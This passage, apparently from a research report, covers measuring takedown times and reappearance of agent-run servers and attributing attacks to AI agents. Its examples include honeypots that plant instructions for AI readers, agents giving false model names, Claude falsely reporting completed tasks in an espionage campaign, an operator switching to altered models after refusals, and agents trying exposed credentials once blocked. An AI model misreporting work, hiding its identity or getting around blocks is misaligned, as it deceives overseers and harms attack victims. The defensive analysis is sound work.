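The limits of 40% and 80% come from assuming that hosts would have removed either none or all of the 40 abandoned servers by day 30, so they don't depend on constant hazards.

Recording warnings can narrow this range. If the defenders in the other example know which servers received notices, they can compare the 40 that agents left with the 10 where agents stayed after a notice. Hosts removed all 10, which suggests they would have removed the 40 as well and gives the correct 50%. This works only if hosts would have treated both groups alike, and they might have dropped some of the 40 cases if the agents had stayed and appealed.

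Defenders can also follow the operation across assets. *Reflection on modern methods* (2021) contrasts competing-risks models, which follow a case only until its first event, with multi-state models, in which a case can go through one event and then another. If an agent spends ten days on each of three servers before a host removes the third, the asset records show two relocations and a ten-day takedown time, while the operation's record shows that it ran for thirty days. Defenders still don't know how long the first server would have lasted, but the thirty-day figure is more useful for judging persistence. This approach requires reliable links between assets, as does counting returns after a removal.

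### How researchers have identified causes

No published study appears to separate these endings for agent-run servers. Even a sudden stop, such as the end of the agents' edits on the German wiki in June 2026, fits several rows of the first table. The best available evidence comes from domain names.

*The modality of mortality in domain names* (Foremski and Vixie, 2018) followed 23.8 million new domains for a week each, starting from the first lookup observed. The study checked each domain 20 times to see whether it had disappeared from the registry, its own name server had stopped recognising it, or it was on a blocklist, and counted the first of these events as the cause of death. By that measure, 9.3% of domains died within the week: 6.7% through blocklisting, 2.5% through deletion by the registrar and 0.2% at the company hosting the name server.

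However, a blocklisted domain is still running, and many users can still reach it, so counting blocklisting as a death hides any later deletion. Foremski and Vixie also report that 4.0% of domains were both blocklisted and deleted during the week, and that the blocklists missed 26% of the deleted ones. These figures imply that about 5.4% of new domains were deleted within a week, more than twice the 2.5% in the list of causes. The larger figure is the better measure of how many domains registrars remove, assuming that registrars rather than customers made the deletions.

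That assumption is hard to check. Studying short-lived domains, Sommese and colleagues found 555,491 new domains that appeared in the daily snapshots but were deleted early, about 10% of the new domains they detected. They thought registrars had probably forced these removals and considered voluntary cancellation exceptionally rare, but blocklists had flagged only 6.6% of the deleted domains as malicious.

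Thottungal Valapu and colleagues interpret similar deletions differently. Of the certificates in their study whose domains had died, 39.6% belonged to domains that lasted five days or less. Customers can cheaply discard a domain that early, so the researchers suggest that somebody may have been registering names in bulk and dropping them. They acknowledge that registrars could have removed the domains for abuse instead. The two explanations have opposite implications for defence, and it's impossible to tell from a deletion date alone which is right.

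The same study found a second peak in deletions at about 16 days and attributed at least 20% of the deaths to abuse. But Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues (2025) note in *INFERMAL*, a study of why criminals choose particular registrars, that ICANN allows registrars 15 days after registration to verify a customer's contact details. Some of the domains that disappeared on day 16 may instead have failed that check.

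Timing is better evidence when an asset reaches the end of a paid period. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues also studied domains linked to cryptocurrency wallets and to a library of Java software. Most of the domains that died did so just after a whole number of years, when renewal was due. Only 2.4% of deaths among the wallet domains and 1.0% among the Java domains came in the first year, before any renewal was due. Similarly, an agent-run server that stops at the end of a monthly billing period is more likely to have gone unpaid than one that stops in the middle.

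Direct signs of a takedown are more reliable than timing. In *Cracking the Wall of Confinement*, Alowaisheq, Wang and colleagues (2019) counted a domain as taken down only if a registry or registrar had placed it on hold or its traffic went to a known sinkhole, a server that defenders use to receive visits to seized domains. They found 625,692 such domains among about a million malicious ones, but this 60% share isn't a takedown rate because they had collected more than half of the million by looking up which domains had pointed to sinkholes.

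Evidence of why an asset went offline can also disappear. Alowaisheq and colleagues explain that a domain on hold usually stays that way until its registration expires. A researcher who first checks after that date may record a lapsed payment when the cause was a takedown months earlier. Hosts may also delete their records of a suspended account, so defenders should look up the cause soon after an asset stops responding.

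Without such checks, even a figure labelled as a takedown time can include other endings. Lim and colleagues call their 11.5-day average from detection to deregistration a "takedown delay", but registry records don't distinguish removal by a registrar from expiry or cancellation, or show when the phishing stopped. Lim and colleagues also say that attackers tend to use a domain until somebody flags it and then move to a new one, so some domains may have been idle for most of that delay.

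Even a confirmed takedown may not be due to the defender who reported the asset. Nosyk and colleagues reported 768 phishing domains to their registrars and compared them with domains they hadn't reported. After blocklisting, the reported domains lasted 70 minutes on average and the unreported ones lasted 61. The researchers suggest that registrars were already watching the same blocklists, or that other people had also reported the domains.

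The comparison doesn't prove that reports are useless, because it includes only domains that registrars removed within a month. Suppose registrars remove 50 of 100 unreported domains after an hour each and leave the rest alone. If reports lead them to remove 30 more, after two hours each, the average takedown time rises from 60 minutes to 82.5. Judged by that average, the reports would look counterproductive even though they increased the share taken down from 50% to 80%.

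## Measuring reappearance

Even a confirmed takedown achieves little if the operation is running again the next day. People use "reappearance rate" for three quantities: how often the same asset comes back, how often the same operation returns on a new asset, and how much similar activity appears afterwards from any source. Each quantity needs its own denominator and its own way of measuring time.

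| What comes back | Denominator | Clock starts | Clock stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same asset | Assets taken down | Takedown of that asset | The asset is active again |
| The same operation on a new asset | Operations that lost every known asset | Last of those takedowns | First activity on the new asset |
| Similar activity from anyone | None, only a count per week in the same places | Some weeks before the takedown | A date fixed in advance |

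A police campaign against booters, websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, shows how much these figures can differ. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) examines what happened after the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 of the largest booters on 14 December 2022. The seized domains led to a police warning page until their registrations lapsed the following August. Twenty-five of the 48 booters (52%) returned on other domains. Attacks worldwide fell by 20 to 40%, but for six weeks at most.

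Attacks can recover even if no seized booter returns, because customers can switch to a rival. APNIC's *DDoS hide and seek* (2020) noted that, after an earlier seizure of fifteen booter domains in 2018, the misconfigured machines that booters use to amplify attacks probably stayed online, so the remaining booters could keep using them.

Counting assets when the question is about operations also changes the answer. Suppose 20 operations lose 100 servers in total, and only four operations return, each of which lost 20 servers. Then 20% of the operations came back, but they had run 80% of the removed servers. *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (2020), which tested ways of getting owners to fix their websites, handled a similar imbalance by weighting each site by one divided by the number of sites its owner ran.

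### Gap times and follow-up

The *gap time* G is the time from a takedown to the operation's next return. The reappearance rate for a follow-up period w is

R(w) = P(G ≤ w)

An operation that has not returned when observation ends is right-censored, as is a server that is still running. The Indian Express' *China's Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* describes agents on servers linked to Tencent Cloud. Their last recorded activity was on 8 October 2026, six days before researchers reported it, so any gap in activity was then known only to exceed six days.

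A short follow-up period misses operations that return after a long gap. Suppose 100 operations lose all their servers. Thirty return after 5 days, 30 return after 60 days, and 40 never return. A defender who watches for 30 days reports a reappearance rate of 30% and an average gap of 5 days. Another who watches the same operations for 90 days reports 60% and 32.5 days.

Mixing different follow-up times can make a recent burst of takedowns look like a success. Suppose hosts took down those 100 operations 90 days before a report, and another 300 that behave the same way 10 days before it. So far 60 of the older group and 90 of the newer one have returned, so the reported return rate for all 400 is 37.5%. Without the burst, it would have been 60%.

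The Kaplan-Meier method corrects this if a return counts as the event. Of the 400 operations, 120 return on day 5, so 70% are still down. The newer group leaves the risk set on day 10. Of the 70 older operations still down, 30 return on day 60, so the share still down is 0.7 × 40/70, or 40%, and R(60) is 60%. As with takedowns, this assumes that the newer group will behave like the older one after day 10.

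### Hacked websites that host phishing again

After their 2007 work on takedown times, Moore and Clayton studied how often hacked websites host phishing pages again. *Evil Searching*, their Light Blue Touchpaper blog post about the resulting 2009 paper, explains that they counted a recompromise when a new phishing page appeared on the same site at least a week after the earlier one. In 83% of these cases the new page was in a different directory, which they took as a sign that a different attacker had broken in.

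Their rates are therefore mostly about the same asset coming back into use, not about the same operation returning. They measure how well owners repair their sites better than they measure how persistent any attacker is. Clayton (2009), in *What we now know about phishing websites*, gives the figures:

| Sites | Recompromised within 4 weeks | Within 24 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| All phishing sites | 9% | 19% |
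| Sites with public visitor logs | 15% | 33% |
| Public logs, with "evil" searches | 19% | 48% |
| Public logs, without them | 14% | 29% |

An evil search is a web search for hackable sites, such as a search for a software version with a known hole or for tools that an earlier attacker left behind. Moore and Clayton found evil searches in the visitor logs of 204 of the 2,486 sites they examined. They acknowledge that sites with public logs may be less secure than others.

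Another reason to treat the 48% with care is that a site may be in the evil-search group only because its second attacker left a search term in the log. In 25 cases the logs were detailed enough to compare the date of an evil search with that of a second break-in, and 20 of the searches happened on the same day as the break-in. The 48% shows that attackers use search engines to find sites, but it would be a poor estimate of the risk of a second break-in at a site that somebody has merely searched for.

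The slides *Survival analysis techniques for studying cybercrime* (Moore, 2012) show how the study handled censoring. They list 14 sites with evil searches, three of which attackers compromised again after 8, 22 and 31 days. The other 11 are censored on 31 March 2008, after 52 to 140 days. None of the 14 was observed for 24 weeks, so estimating a 24-week recompromise rate also requires data from sites compromised before mid-October 2007.

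These data measure the time from the first compromise to the second, so they include the time that the first phishing page was up. According to Clayton, phishing pages on hacked machines lasted 49 hours on average in January 2008. Two days hardly matter over 24 weeks, but they could be a quarter of an eight-day gap.

The one-week rule also leaves out fast returns. In Moore's example, a page imitating Lloyds TSB appeared on a site on 30 November 2007. Two days later, somebody reached the site by searching for a vulnerable program, and on 4 December a page imitating US Bank appeared in another directory. The second page looks like the work of a different attacker, but the rule excludes it because it appeared only four and a half days after the first. The rule would also exclude more than half of the booters' returns, since their median gap was 19 hours.

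### Linking a return to the right operation

Missed links lower the measured reappearance rate, and false links raise it. Suppose 100 operations lose their assets and 40 of them return. Investigators correctly link 24 of the 40 returns (60%) and wrongly link unrelated activity to 3 of the 60 operations that did not return (5%), so the measured reappearance rate is 27%. If better tracing lets them correctly link 36 of the returns (90%), the measured rate rises to 39%, although the same 40 operations returned.

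If p is the true rate, s the share of returns that investigators link and f the share of the other operations that they link falsely, then

measured rate = s p + f (1 − p)

p = (measured rate − f) / (s − f)

Both measurements give a true rate of 40% with the right values of s and f. But if the defenders didn't realise that their tracing had improved and kept s at 60%, they would correct the 39% to 62% and report a surge in returns.

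Missed links also distort gap times when quick returns are easier to recognise. Suppose 20 of the 40 operations return within a week and investigators link 90% of them, while the other 20 return after two months and investigators link 30%. Investigators still link 60% of returns overall, but 18 of the 24 correctly linked returns are quick, so three quarters of the recorded gaps are under a week when the true share is half.

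Longer follow-up catches more late returns but also allows more time for false links. If investigators wrongly link unrelated activity to 5% of ended operations each month, 46% of them will have a false link after a year even if none returned.

Reappearance is unusually easy to measure for booters, because their operators have to tell customers where the service has moved. Vu and colleagues found the new domains mainly through the operators' own Telegram channels. In the first wave, 76% of the new domains closely resembled the old ones. Even so, some of the 23 booters that seemed to have gone for good could have quietly started again under other names. A hidden agent with no customers has no reason to announce its return, so investigators would probably link far fewer reappearances to the original agents.

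### Operations that return more than once

On 5 May 2023, police seized 13 more domains, belonging to 11 booters, and all 11 returned. The reappearance rate had risen from 52% to 100%, but nine of the 11 booters had already come back from a seizure in December. Booters that gave up after the first wave could not be in the second, so the 100% rate is based mostly on operators who had already returned once.

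Whether services appear to return faster or slower depends on when measurement starts. The median time to return rose from 19 hours to 42 when measured from seizure, but fell from 8 hours to 2 when measured from registration of the new domain. Vu and colleagues suggest that operators had become better prepared, but consider the groups too small to test the differences reliably. Seizure is the better starting point for measuring how long a service was down, because registration can be badly misleading. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) found that one booter seized in 2018 had a replacement domain that had been registered since June but stayed unused until December. The new domain joined the million most popular websites within three days of the seizure, but measuring from registration would give a gap of about six months.

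A return is also not a full recovery. The domains on which booters came back attracted 80 to 90% fewer visitors than before.

Ordinary survival analysis allows only one event per case. *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*, for example, had to assume that a website stayed fixed once its owner had fixed it. *Recurrent-event methods* allow an operation to go down and return many times. An operation that hosts take down on day 0 might return on day 5, go down on day 8, return on day 20, go down on day 26 and still be down on day 60. The two completed periods of downtime average 8.5 days, but that average leaves out the last 34 days. With those days included, the operation returned twice in 51 days of downtime, or once every 25.5 days.

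Per Kragh Andersen and Richard Gill published a standard regression model for such data in 1982. In their model, the hazard of a return at time t since the first takedown is

h(t) = Y(t) h₀(t) exp(βx)

Here Y(t) is 1 while the operation is down and 0 while it is running, h₀(t) is a baseline rate, and x is a feature such as the method of takedown. If x is 1 when police seize the domain and 0 when a host only disconnects the server, exp(β) is the return rate after a seizure divided by the return rate after a disconnection. The model assumes that earlier returns affect the next one only through x, an assumption that fails if operators learn from each takedown.

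*Gap-time models* restart the clock at every takedown, so they suit the question of how soon operations come back. Ross Prentice, Benjamin Williams and Arthur Peterson published a version in 1981 that gives first returns, second returns and so on separate baseline rates. This lets the rate change as operations learn, but only operations that have already returned once can contribute to the second baseline. Comparing the first and second baselines can therefore repeat the mistake of comparing the two booter waves.

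Operations also differ in how readily they return. A *frailty model* represents this by multiplying each operation's hazard by its own factor Z, which usually follows a gamma distribution with mean 1 and variance θ. For an operation that has returned k times, when an average one would have returned Λ times in the same amount of downtime, the estimate of Z is

(k + 1/θ) / (Λ + 1/θ)

If the average operation returns once per 50 days of downtime and θ is 1, then Λ is 2 after 100 days of downtime. An operation with five returns has an estimated factor of 6/3, or 2, so its expected rate is one return every 25 days. An operation with no returns has an estimated factor of 1/3, so its expected rate is one return every 150 days.

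Pooling every gap gives the most weight to the operations that return most often. Suppose one operation comes back 20 times, always after 5 days, and nine others come back once each, after 50 days. The 29 pooled gaps have a median of 5 days and an average of about 19. Averaging within each operation first, then across the ten operations, gives 45.5 days, which better describes a typical operation. The pooled figure is more relevant to a host's workload, because the operation that keeps returning causes most of the work.

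Real data can be just as lopsided. *Just Dork and Crawl* (2025) followed 346 pages on Indonesian websites that attackers had altered to promote illegal gambling. Over a month, 287 of them were clean at least once. Attackers had altered 102 of those only once, but the rest went through repeated cycles, up to 112. The 102 pages supply no completed gaps, while the most affected page supplies more than a hundred. Some of the cycles may not be real, because a page also counted as clean when the crawler couldn't reach it, and 112 cycles in a month is nearly four a day.

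The simplest remedy is to analyse only the first gap of each operation, using Kaplan-Meier to account for operations that have not returned. In 1999, Mei-Cheng Wang and Shu-Hui Chang published a method that also uses the later gaps but gives every operation the same total weight. The method assumes that an operation's gaps follow the same distribution throughout, so it isn't suitable if the operation returns faster with practice.

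### Never returning and not returning yet

Some operations end for good. A *cure model*, which takes its name from patients whose disease never comes back, includes them as a fixed share π:

P(G > g) = π + (1 − π) S₁(g)

S₁(g) is the share of eventual returners whose gap is longer than g. As g increases, the curve falls towards π and levels off. It can also flatten temporarily while some operations have yet to return. In the earlier example, where 30 operations return after 5 days and 30 after 60, a defender who stops watching on day 30 sees no returns for the last 25 days and estimates that 70% will never come back, when the true share is 40%.

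The recompromise rates for phishing sites show how hard it is to separate "never" from "not yet" even with months of data. If the rate of the first four weeks had continued, more than 40% of sites would have been hosting phishing again by 24 weeks, but only 19% were. One explanation is that most owners fixed their sites properly and were safe from then on. Another is that every site remained at risk, but some were much easier to find or break into than others. A cure model with a constant hazard for the unfixed sites and a gamma frailty model can both match the published 9% and 19% exactly, ignoring the one-week rule. Their forecasts then diverge:

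| Model | 4 weeks | 24 weeks | 1 year | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cure | 9% | 19% | 19.5% | 19.5% |
| Frailty | 9% | 19% | 23% | 32% |

Under the frailty model, every site is eventually compromised again, though for many this would take centuries. Only longer follow-up could distinguish the two models.

The observation period needed depends on how quickly the known returners come back. The booters that returned in the first wave took 66 hours on average, and Vu and colleagues collected messages from booter channels for nine months after that seizure. Most of the other 23 had therefore probably given up, at least under their old names. Six days without activity is much weaker evidence that an agent has stopped. On the German wiki, agent edits stopped in June 2026 and briefly resumed in July.

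Even unlimited follow-up doesn't correct for returns that investigators fail to link. In the linkage example, where 60% of operations really stay away, the measured curve levels off at 73%. A cure model would treat the operations with missed links as permanently gone.

### Copies that survive the takedown

Gap times are valid only if an operation stops before it returns, and an agent that can copy itself may never stop. Suppose each operation runs five copies, and defenders find each copy with a probability of 80%, independently of the others. They will find all five copies in only 33% of operations (0.8⁵). If they discover the remaining copies a month later and mistake them for new ones, they will report a reappearance rate of 67%, even though no operation has launched a new copy.

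Phishing has a simpler version of this problem. *Dead Phish* tracked the machines behind phishing sites directly and could keep monitoring them after their domain records were gone. If an attacker points a new domain at a machine that is still running, the site seems to return even though the machine never went down. The unused domain from 2018 is a different case, because a spare that does nothing until the takedown leaves a real gap in service, unlike a second running copy.

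Defenders can separate many of these cases by establishing when the newly found asset was first active. If it was active before the takedown, it is a surviving copy, and the operation doesn't belong in the denominator of the return rate because it never went down. Suppose 67 of 100 operations seem to reappear. Of those, 30 had a surviving copy, 10 started a new copy after the takedown, and 27 can't be classified from the records. If all 27 had surviving copies, 10 of the 43 operations that went down returned, or 23%. If all 27 started new copies, 37 of 70 returned, or 53%. Defenders should report that range instead of the 67%.

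If copies are constantly starting and ending, there may be no moment when the whole operation is down, and gap times no longer mean anything. Comparing how fast copies multiply with how fast hosts remove them is then more useful. Suppose each copy makes another every 20 days on average, and hosts remove each copy after 30 days on average. In the simplest model, where copies start and end independently at constant rates, the chance that an operation with k copies ever dies out is (20/30)ᵏ, which is 67% for one copy and 13% for five. If hosts shorten the average lifetime to 20 days or less, the operation is certain to die out eventually. Copies that share an account or a payment method are easier to remove together, which would improve the defenders' chances.

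## Telling agent-run assets from human-run ones

All the calculations so far assume that a server labelled as agent-run really has an agent in control. Defenders usually have to infer this from traces, and the claim that "an AI agent did it" combines answers to four questions:

- Is an agent, an ordinary script or a person operating the asset?
- How much does a person direct the operation?
- Whose agent is it, and whose model does it run on?
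- Did the agent's developer or its user approve of what it is doing?

Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose a similar list of six questions, but the first is which activity is agentic and which is human-directed. Much activity is both, because most agents work for someone.

Suppose an employee asks an agent to track a competitor's prices. The agent rents a server on a company card and checks the prices every hour. An investigator could get any one of the answers wrong and the other three right:

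| Question | True answer | Mistaken answer | What could cause the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, script or person? | An agent | A script | The server makes the same request every hour |
| How much direction? | The employee set the task and left it alone | The employee approves each step | The agent often pauses, but only because the competitor's website is slow |
| Whose agent and model? | The employee's agent, on a model from developer A | The employee's agent, on a model from developer B | The agent gives the wrong name when a website asks |
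| Who approved? | The employee, but not the employer | The employer | The company's card paid for the server |

The line between an agent and a script is partly a matter of definition. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) counts software as an agent only if it runs a loop that turns a model's output into actions, which makes some malware hard to classify. PROMPTFLUX, which Google documented in 2025, uses a model to rewrite its source code every hour (Mittelsteadt et al.). The model writes the code but doesn't choose each action as it happens, so PROMPTFLUX is probably closer to a script. LAMEHUG, which Russian state-sponsored attackers used against Ukrainian targets in 2025, is closer to an agent because a model generated its commands during the attack. Analysts could disagree about either one, so anyone who publishes a count of agent-run assets needs to say which definition they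 used.

Human direction is a matter of degree, and it can change during an asset's life. A person might spend a day setting up a server with an agent and then not look at it for a month.

An agent can be correctly attributed to several parties. *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* describes one operator whose software divided an attack campaign among Claude, Qwen and DeepSeek models, which come from three different companies. The machine running the model may belong to yet another party. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* describes a request that reached a language model on an exposed server and listed 150 tools for the model to use, many of them for attacks. According to Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction*, attackers use such servers to run agents against third parties without the server owners' knowledge, which makes the owners victims too.

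Whether an agent counts as approved depends on whose approval matters. In a 2025 global survey that Canale and Soulis cite, 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies. An agent run in breach of those policies has its user's approval but not the organisation's. People can also approve a task without approving the agent's method.

These distinctions affect what defenders do next. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise, run four times by the research organisation RAND, in which participants played senior US officials advising the president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue agent. Many also thought that an effective response to a rogue agent might be nearly impossible, because the attack in the scenario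 had spread through so many systems. The exercise can't show what real officials would do, but it suggests that blaming the wrong culprit could commit them to the wrong plan. Attribution also matters for a single server. If a developer's agent is running the server, one message to the developer may be enough to stop the agent, but that won't work if the agent runs on a private copy of an open model.

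### Kinds of evidence and who can see them

Each observer has only part of the evidence. The victim of an attack sees incoming requests, the hosting company sees a customer account, and the model's provider sees the model's conversation with whoever is using it.

| Evidence | Who can see it | What it helps to establish | Why it can mislead or be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response timing | Whoever runs the system that the asset contacts | Whether a person is typing, and perhaps how closely one is supervising | Scripts are fast too, and agents can be slow |
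| Reaction to planted text | Whoever controls a page or server that the agent reads | Whether something that understands language is reading | A person can play along, and an agent can ignore the text |
| The name an agent gives | Anyone who asks for it | Which model it runs on | Agents often give false names |
| Writing style | Anyone who receives enough text | Which model it runs on | The investigator needs samples from that model |
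| Network origin | The contacted system and the hosting company | Which company's machines sent the traffic | It doesn't show which customer or intruder controls the machine |
| Provider logs | The company that runs the model or the agent | Whose account it is, what instructions it got, how often a person stepped in | A model on private hardware leaves none |
| Agent identifier | Any service that checks for one | Who is responsible for the agent and what it may do | Most agents have none, and an intruder may have hijacked one that does |
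| Files on an exposed server | Whoever finds the server | Possibly all four answers | It depends on a mistake by the operator |

Timing is the easiest of these signals to collect. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest that pauses at decision points may mean a person is reviewing the agent's work. This seems plausible, but a pause alone doesn't show what caused it.

Disguise also does not reliably indicate bad intent. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which six of 30 agents tried to pass off their web traffic as a person's. None of the six was malicious. An investigator who assumes that human-looking traffic comes from people will therefore miss some ordinary agents as well as hostile ones.

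Combining kinds of evidence helps only if they can be wrong independently. For example, a fast reply and a correct response to planted text are stronger evidence together than either is alone, because humans who play along with the text usually reply slowly. A hosting company's address and the name of its own proxy server add little to each other, since both only identify the same company.

### Palisade's honeypot

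Palisade Research set up decoy servers in late 2024 in an early attempt to count AI agents among real attackers. Reworr and Volkov (2025) report in *LLM Agent Honeypot* that the servers received 8,130,731 attack attempts in about three months. They identified eight potential AI agents.

The decoys accepted remote logins at ten network addresses in several countries. Reworr and Volkov used two tests to separate agents from other visitors. For the first, they planted messages addressed to language models in the login banner, in the output of common commands and in some files. One message asked the visitor to run a made-up command that included the name of the first US president. An ordinary attack script can't comply because it doesn't understand the message, but a person can.

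The second test measured reply speed. In trials before the launch, agents the researchers built on GPT-4o typically replied within 1.7 seconds, while people needed several seconds to read and type. Most of the ordinary bots that attacked the decoys also replied in under 1.7 seconds. Speed can therefore separate agents from people but not from ordinary bots, so the method needs both tests.

Two sessions show how the tests can agree or conflict. In one, the visitor followed the planted text with a median response time of 1.7 seconds, so it passed both tests, though it didn't reveal its instructions when the decoy asked for them. In the other, the visitor also followed the text but often took more than ten seconds between commands. Reworr and Volkov thought this was probably a person playing along, though they couldn't rule out a slow agent. They counted any visitor that passed the planted-text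 test as a "potential" agent, so the headline figure includes at least one visitor they thought was probably human.

With so many attempts, most detections can be false even if the test is very accurate. If visitors who weren't agents passed the planted-text test once in every million attempts, they would produce eight detections. The study can't rule this out because nobody knows what the visitors really were. It also can't measure how many agents read the planted text and ignored it.

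Mittelsteadt and colleagues report that by early 2026 the project had recorded over 21 million attempts and 14 potential agents, three of which passed both tests. The first eight million attempts had produced eight potential agents, so the next 13 million or so produced only six. These numbers are too small to establish a trend, and even a real fall would be hard to interpret, because newer models are better at resisting planted instructions. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) calls the technique generally unreliable against the most capable models. The number of attacking agents could have grown while the share that followed the planted instructions shrank.

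Mittelsteadt and colleagues conclude that autonomous hacking agents exist and can be detected, but are not yet a significant force in real attacks. Their honeypot is better evidence that these agents exist and can be detected than that they play a minor role in attacks. They note that most of its traffic was probably opportunistic scanning of low-value targets, and that the method covers only fully autonomous agents. An attacker who uses an agent against a specific company has no reason to visit a random decoy.

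They also write that honeypots give alerts with almost no false positives, since a decoy has no legitimate users. That is true if an alert means only that a visitor is suspicious, but it doesn't establish how often a decoy misclassifies a person as an agent.

### Measured error rates

Two studies from November 2026 tested labels against known answers, which the honeypot could not do.

Canale and Soulis looked for a way to detect agents that staff run on company computers without permission. They argue that every agent has a "behavioural twin", a program with the same structure that connects to an ordinary online service instead of an AI one. An administrator's script, for example, keeps a connection open and runs commands just as an agent does. In a test with 12 artificial agents, three other AI components and nine harmless workloads, two simple rules based on behaviour flagged every twin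 as an agent. A detector that also checked which remote service a program contacted flagged none of the twins and found every agent in most of the five repeats.

The detector missed agents mainly because of timing. A single scan caught an intermittently active agent only about a third of the time. If scans were independent, eight hourly ones would miss such an agent only about 4% of the time. Canale and Soulis say that their bench, which ran on a single workstation, is too small to rank detectors. The detector also needs access to the computer itself, which an employer has. A researcher looking at a suspicious server from outside has only the kind of behavioural evidence that failed on the twins.

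Pasquini and colleagues instead studied whether the target of an attack can tell which model is behind it. They built decoy services that asked visitors to name their model. Two of the decoys also asked for short work documents, such as a risk assessment, before handing over fake credentials. They then attacked the decoys with agents running on 15 known models.

| Basis for naming the model | Share of runs with the right model |
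|---|---|
| First name the agent gave | 76% |
| First plausible name, after discarding common false ones | 89% |
| Writing style alone | 45% and 54% |
| Plausible name if there was one, otherwise writing style | 91% and 92% |

The first two rows combine results from three decoys, and the other rows give separate results for the two that collected writing. Random guessing among 15 models would be right about 7% of the time, so 45% accuracy is informative, but more than half of the attributions are still wrong.

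False names were common even though nobody had told these agents to hide. In 32% of runs the agent gave at least one, and in 7% it gave only false ones. About half of the false names were placeholders, such as "test/test", and about a third belonged to retired models. On one decoy, agents running on 13 of the 15 models claimed at some point to be the same old version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A defender who just counted the names would conclude that this model was behind attacks of every kind. In an extreme case, an agent running on Grok 4.6 tried 41 different names in 123 attempts and gave its true name only once.

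Accuracy also varied by model, from 79% for Hy3 to 100% for Grok 4.6 when the researchers used both the agent's name and its writing. When they told agents to conceal their identity, the names became useless, but the writing still helped identify the model.

In a separate test, the researchers identified the *harness*, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its commands, in 92% of runs. The test included only four harnesses, and one ran with a single model, so its results could partly reflect the model.

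These figures don't measure how accurately the method detects agents. Every visitor in the experiment was an agent, so the study couldn't measure how often the method would mistake a person for one. The writing classifier always picks the closest of its known models, so it would also assign a model to text a person typed. The 90% figure applies only when an investigator already knows that the visitor is an agent. Even then, knowing the model doesn't identify the person using it, because thousands of unrelated people may use the same one.

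### When the provider has the records

AI providers can use their logs to answer questions that no outside test can. The best-known example is the Claude Code espionage campaign of September 2025, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002. Anthropic could examine the activity directly, so there was no doubt that the model was its own. Its judgement that the Chinese state sponsored the group needs separate evidence.

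Outsiders could check very little of this. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, explains that Anthropic's report included no *indicators of compromise*. These are traces of an attack, such as particular tools or network addresses, that other defenders can search for. Other organisations therefore couldn't use the report to find out whether the same group had attacked them. Murray also reports that many people in the security industry thought the AI's actual role was unclear.

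The much-quoted figure of 80 to 90% doesn't establish what role people played. Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe it as the share of the operation that agents automated, while Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026), in *When AI Agents Attack*, describe it as the share that the AI carried out without human guidance. These claims differ because an agent can automate a step that a person ordered. Suppose people carry out ten of a campaign's 100 steps. They are firmly in charge if those ten steps are choosing the targets and approving each break-in, but barely involved if the steps are restarting crashed programs. The agent's share is 90% in both cases. The number of decisions people made, and what they decided, would be more useful than the percentage.

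Logs can also contain false statements. The attackers told Claude it was helping authorised security testers, so anyone who believed the conversation would think the targets had approved. Claude also often claimed to have completed tasks it hadn't, so an estimate of the agent's share based on its own progress reports would be too high.

In 2026, OpenAI used its own records to trace the attack on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, to its agents. OpenAI also told the Australian authorities about the agent in their Medicare statistics portal. A developer's records are probably the best evidence of whose agent was responsible. They are weaker evidence of whether anyone directed or approved the agent's actions, because outsiders have to trust the company's account of its own conduct.

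As attackers spread their work across several models, each provider will see only some of the requests, and those may look harmless on their own. Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe a campaign against the Mexican government that combined Claude Code with GPT-4.1.

Provider logs can omit the most important part of an attack. One example is BOSSAI, a system that the security company Acronis discovered in 2026. According to Acronis' *BOSSAI*, a lone operator in Taiwan used 12 agents to target hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. Commercial models helped to build the infrastructure but repeatedly refused to take part in the attacks. The operator then switched to models that ran on local hardware and had been altered so that they no longer refused. The commercial providers' logs would therefore show the work on the infrastructure and the refusals, but not the break-ins.

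Acronis could describe the operation in such detail because the infrastructure behind it was exposed. The agents had instructions not to bother the operator, and they passed over some potentially lucrative targets, including a Honduran military base, that they judged out of scope. The operator would presumably have chosen differently. One person therefore ran the campaign, while agents ran its servers from moment to moment. A table with a single "human or AI" column would have to omit one of these facts.

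Exposed files also revealed the campaign that used Claude, Qwen and DeepSeek. Investigators connected five open directories through a shared proxy address (120 matches among the files) and reused accounts. Most evidence of how agents and operators divide their work comes from cases like these, in which the operator left files exposed. Careful operators are probably under-represented, and they may supervise their agents differently.

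### Identifiers for agents

Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend giving agents identifiers, starting with those that deal with hospitals, banks and other critical infrastructure. An agent would send a credential with each request, and the receiving service could check it cryptographically against a registry. The credential could state which model the agent uses, which organisation is responsible for it and what it may do. In their example, a hospital's agent carries a credential that allows it to submit insurance claims.

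This would give direct answers about ownership and approval, which are otherwise the hardest to infer from outside. It would also help researchers measure lifetimes and reappearances, because they could recognise the same agent when it moved to another server. However, they could do so only if each agent had its own identifier. Some existing schemes identify only the organisation, so a researcher couldn't tell whether one agent had moved or a second one had started.

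A valid credential doesn't prove that the agent is behaving as its owner intended. Mittelsteadt and colleagues acknowledge that an identifier alone can't distinguish a hijacked agent from a legitimate one, or show whether its description is accurate. They also expect most agents running on attackers' own models to have no identifier. A missing identifier will mean little until most ordinary agents carry one. Even if 99% of legitimate agents had identifiers, the remaining 1% could outnumber the hostile agents.

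### Agents with no known operator

Agents that appeared on Tencent's cloud servers in autumn 2026 had no obvious owner at first. TechRadar's *‘Thanks again for your help!’* reports that researchers recorded more than 2,600 attempts to get information from Amap, Alibaba's mapping service, between 28 September and 8 October. The agents mostly looked for public details, such as how many entrances a building has. When Amap blocked them, some tried other routes, including exposed credentials.

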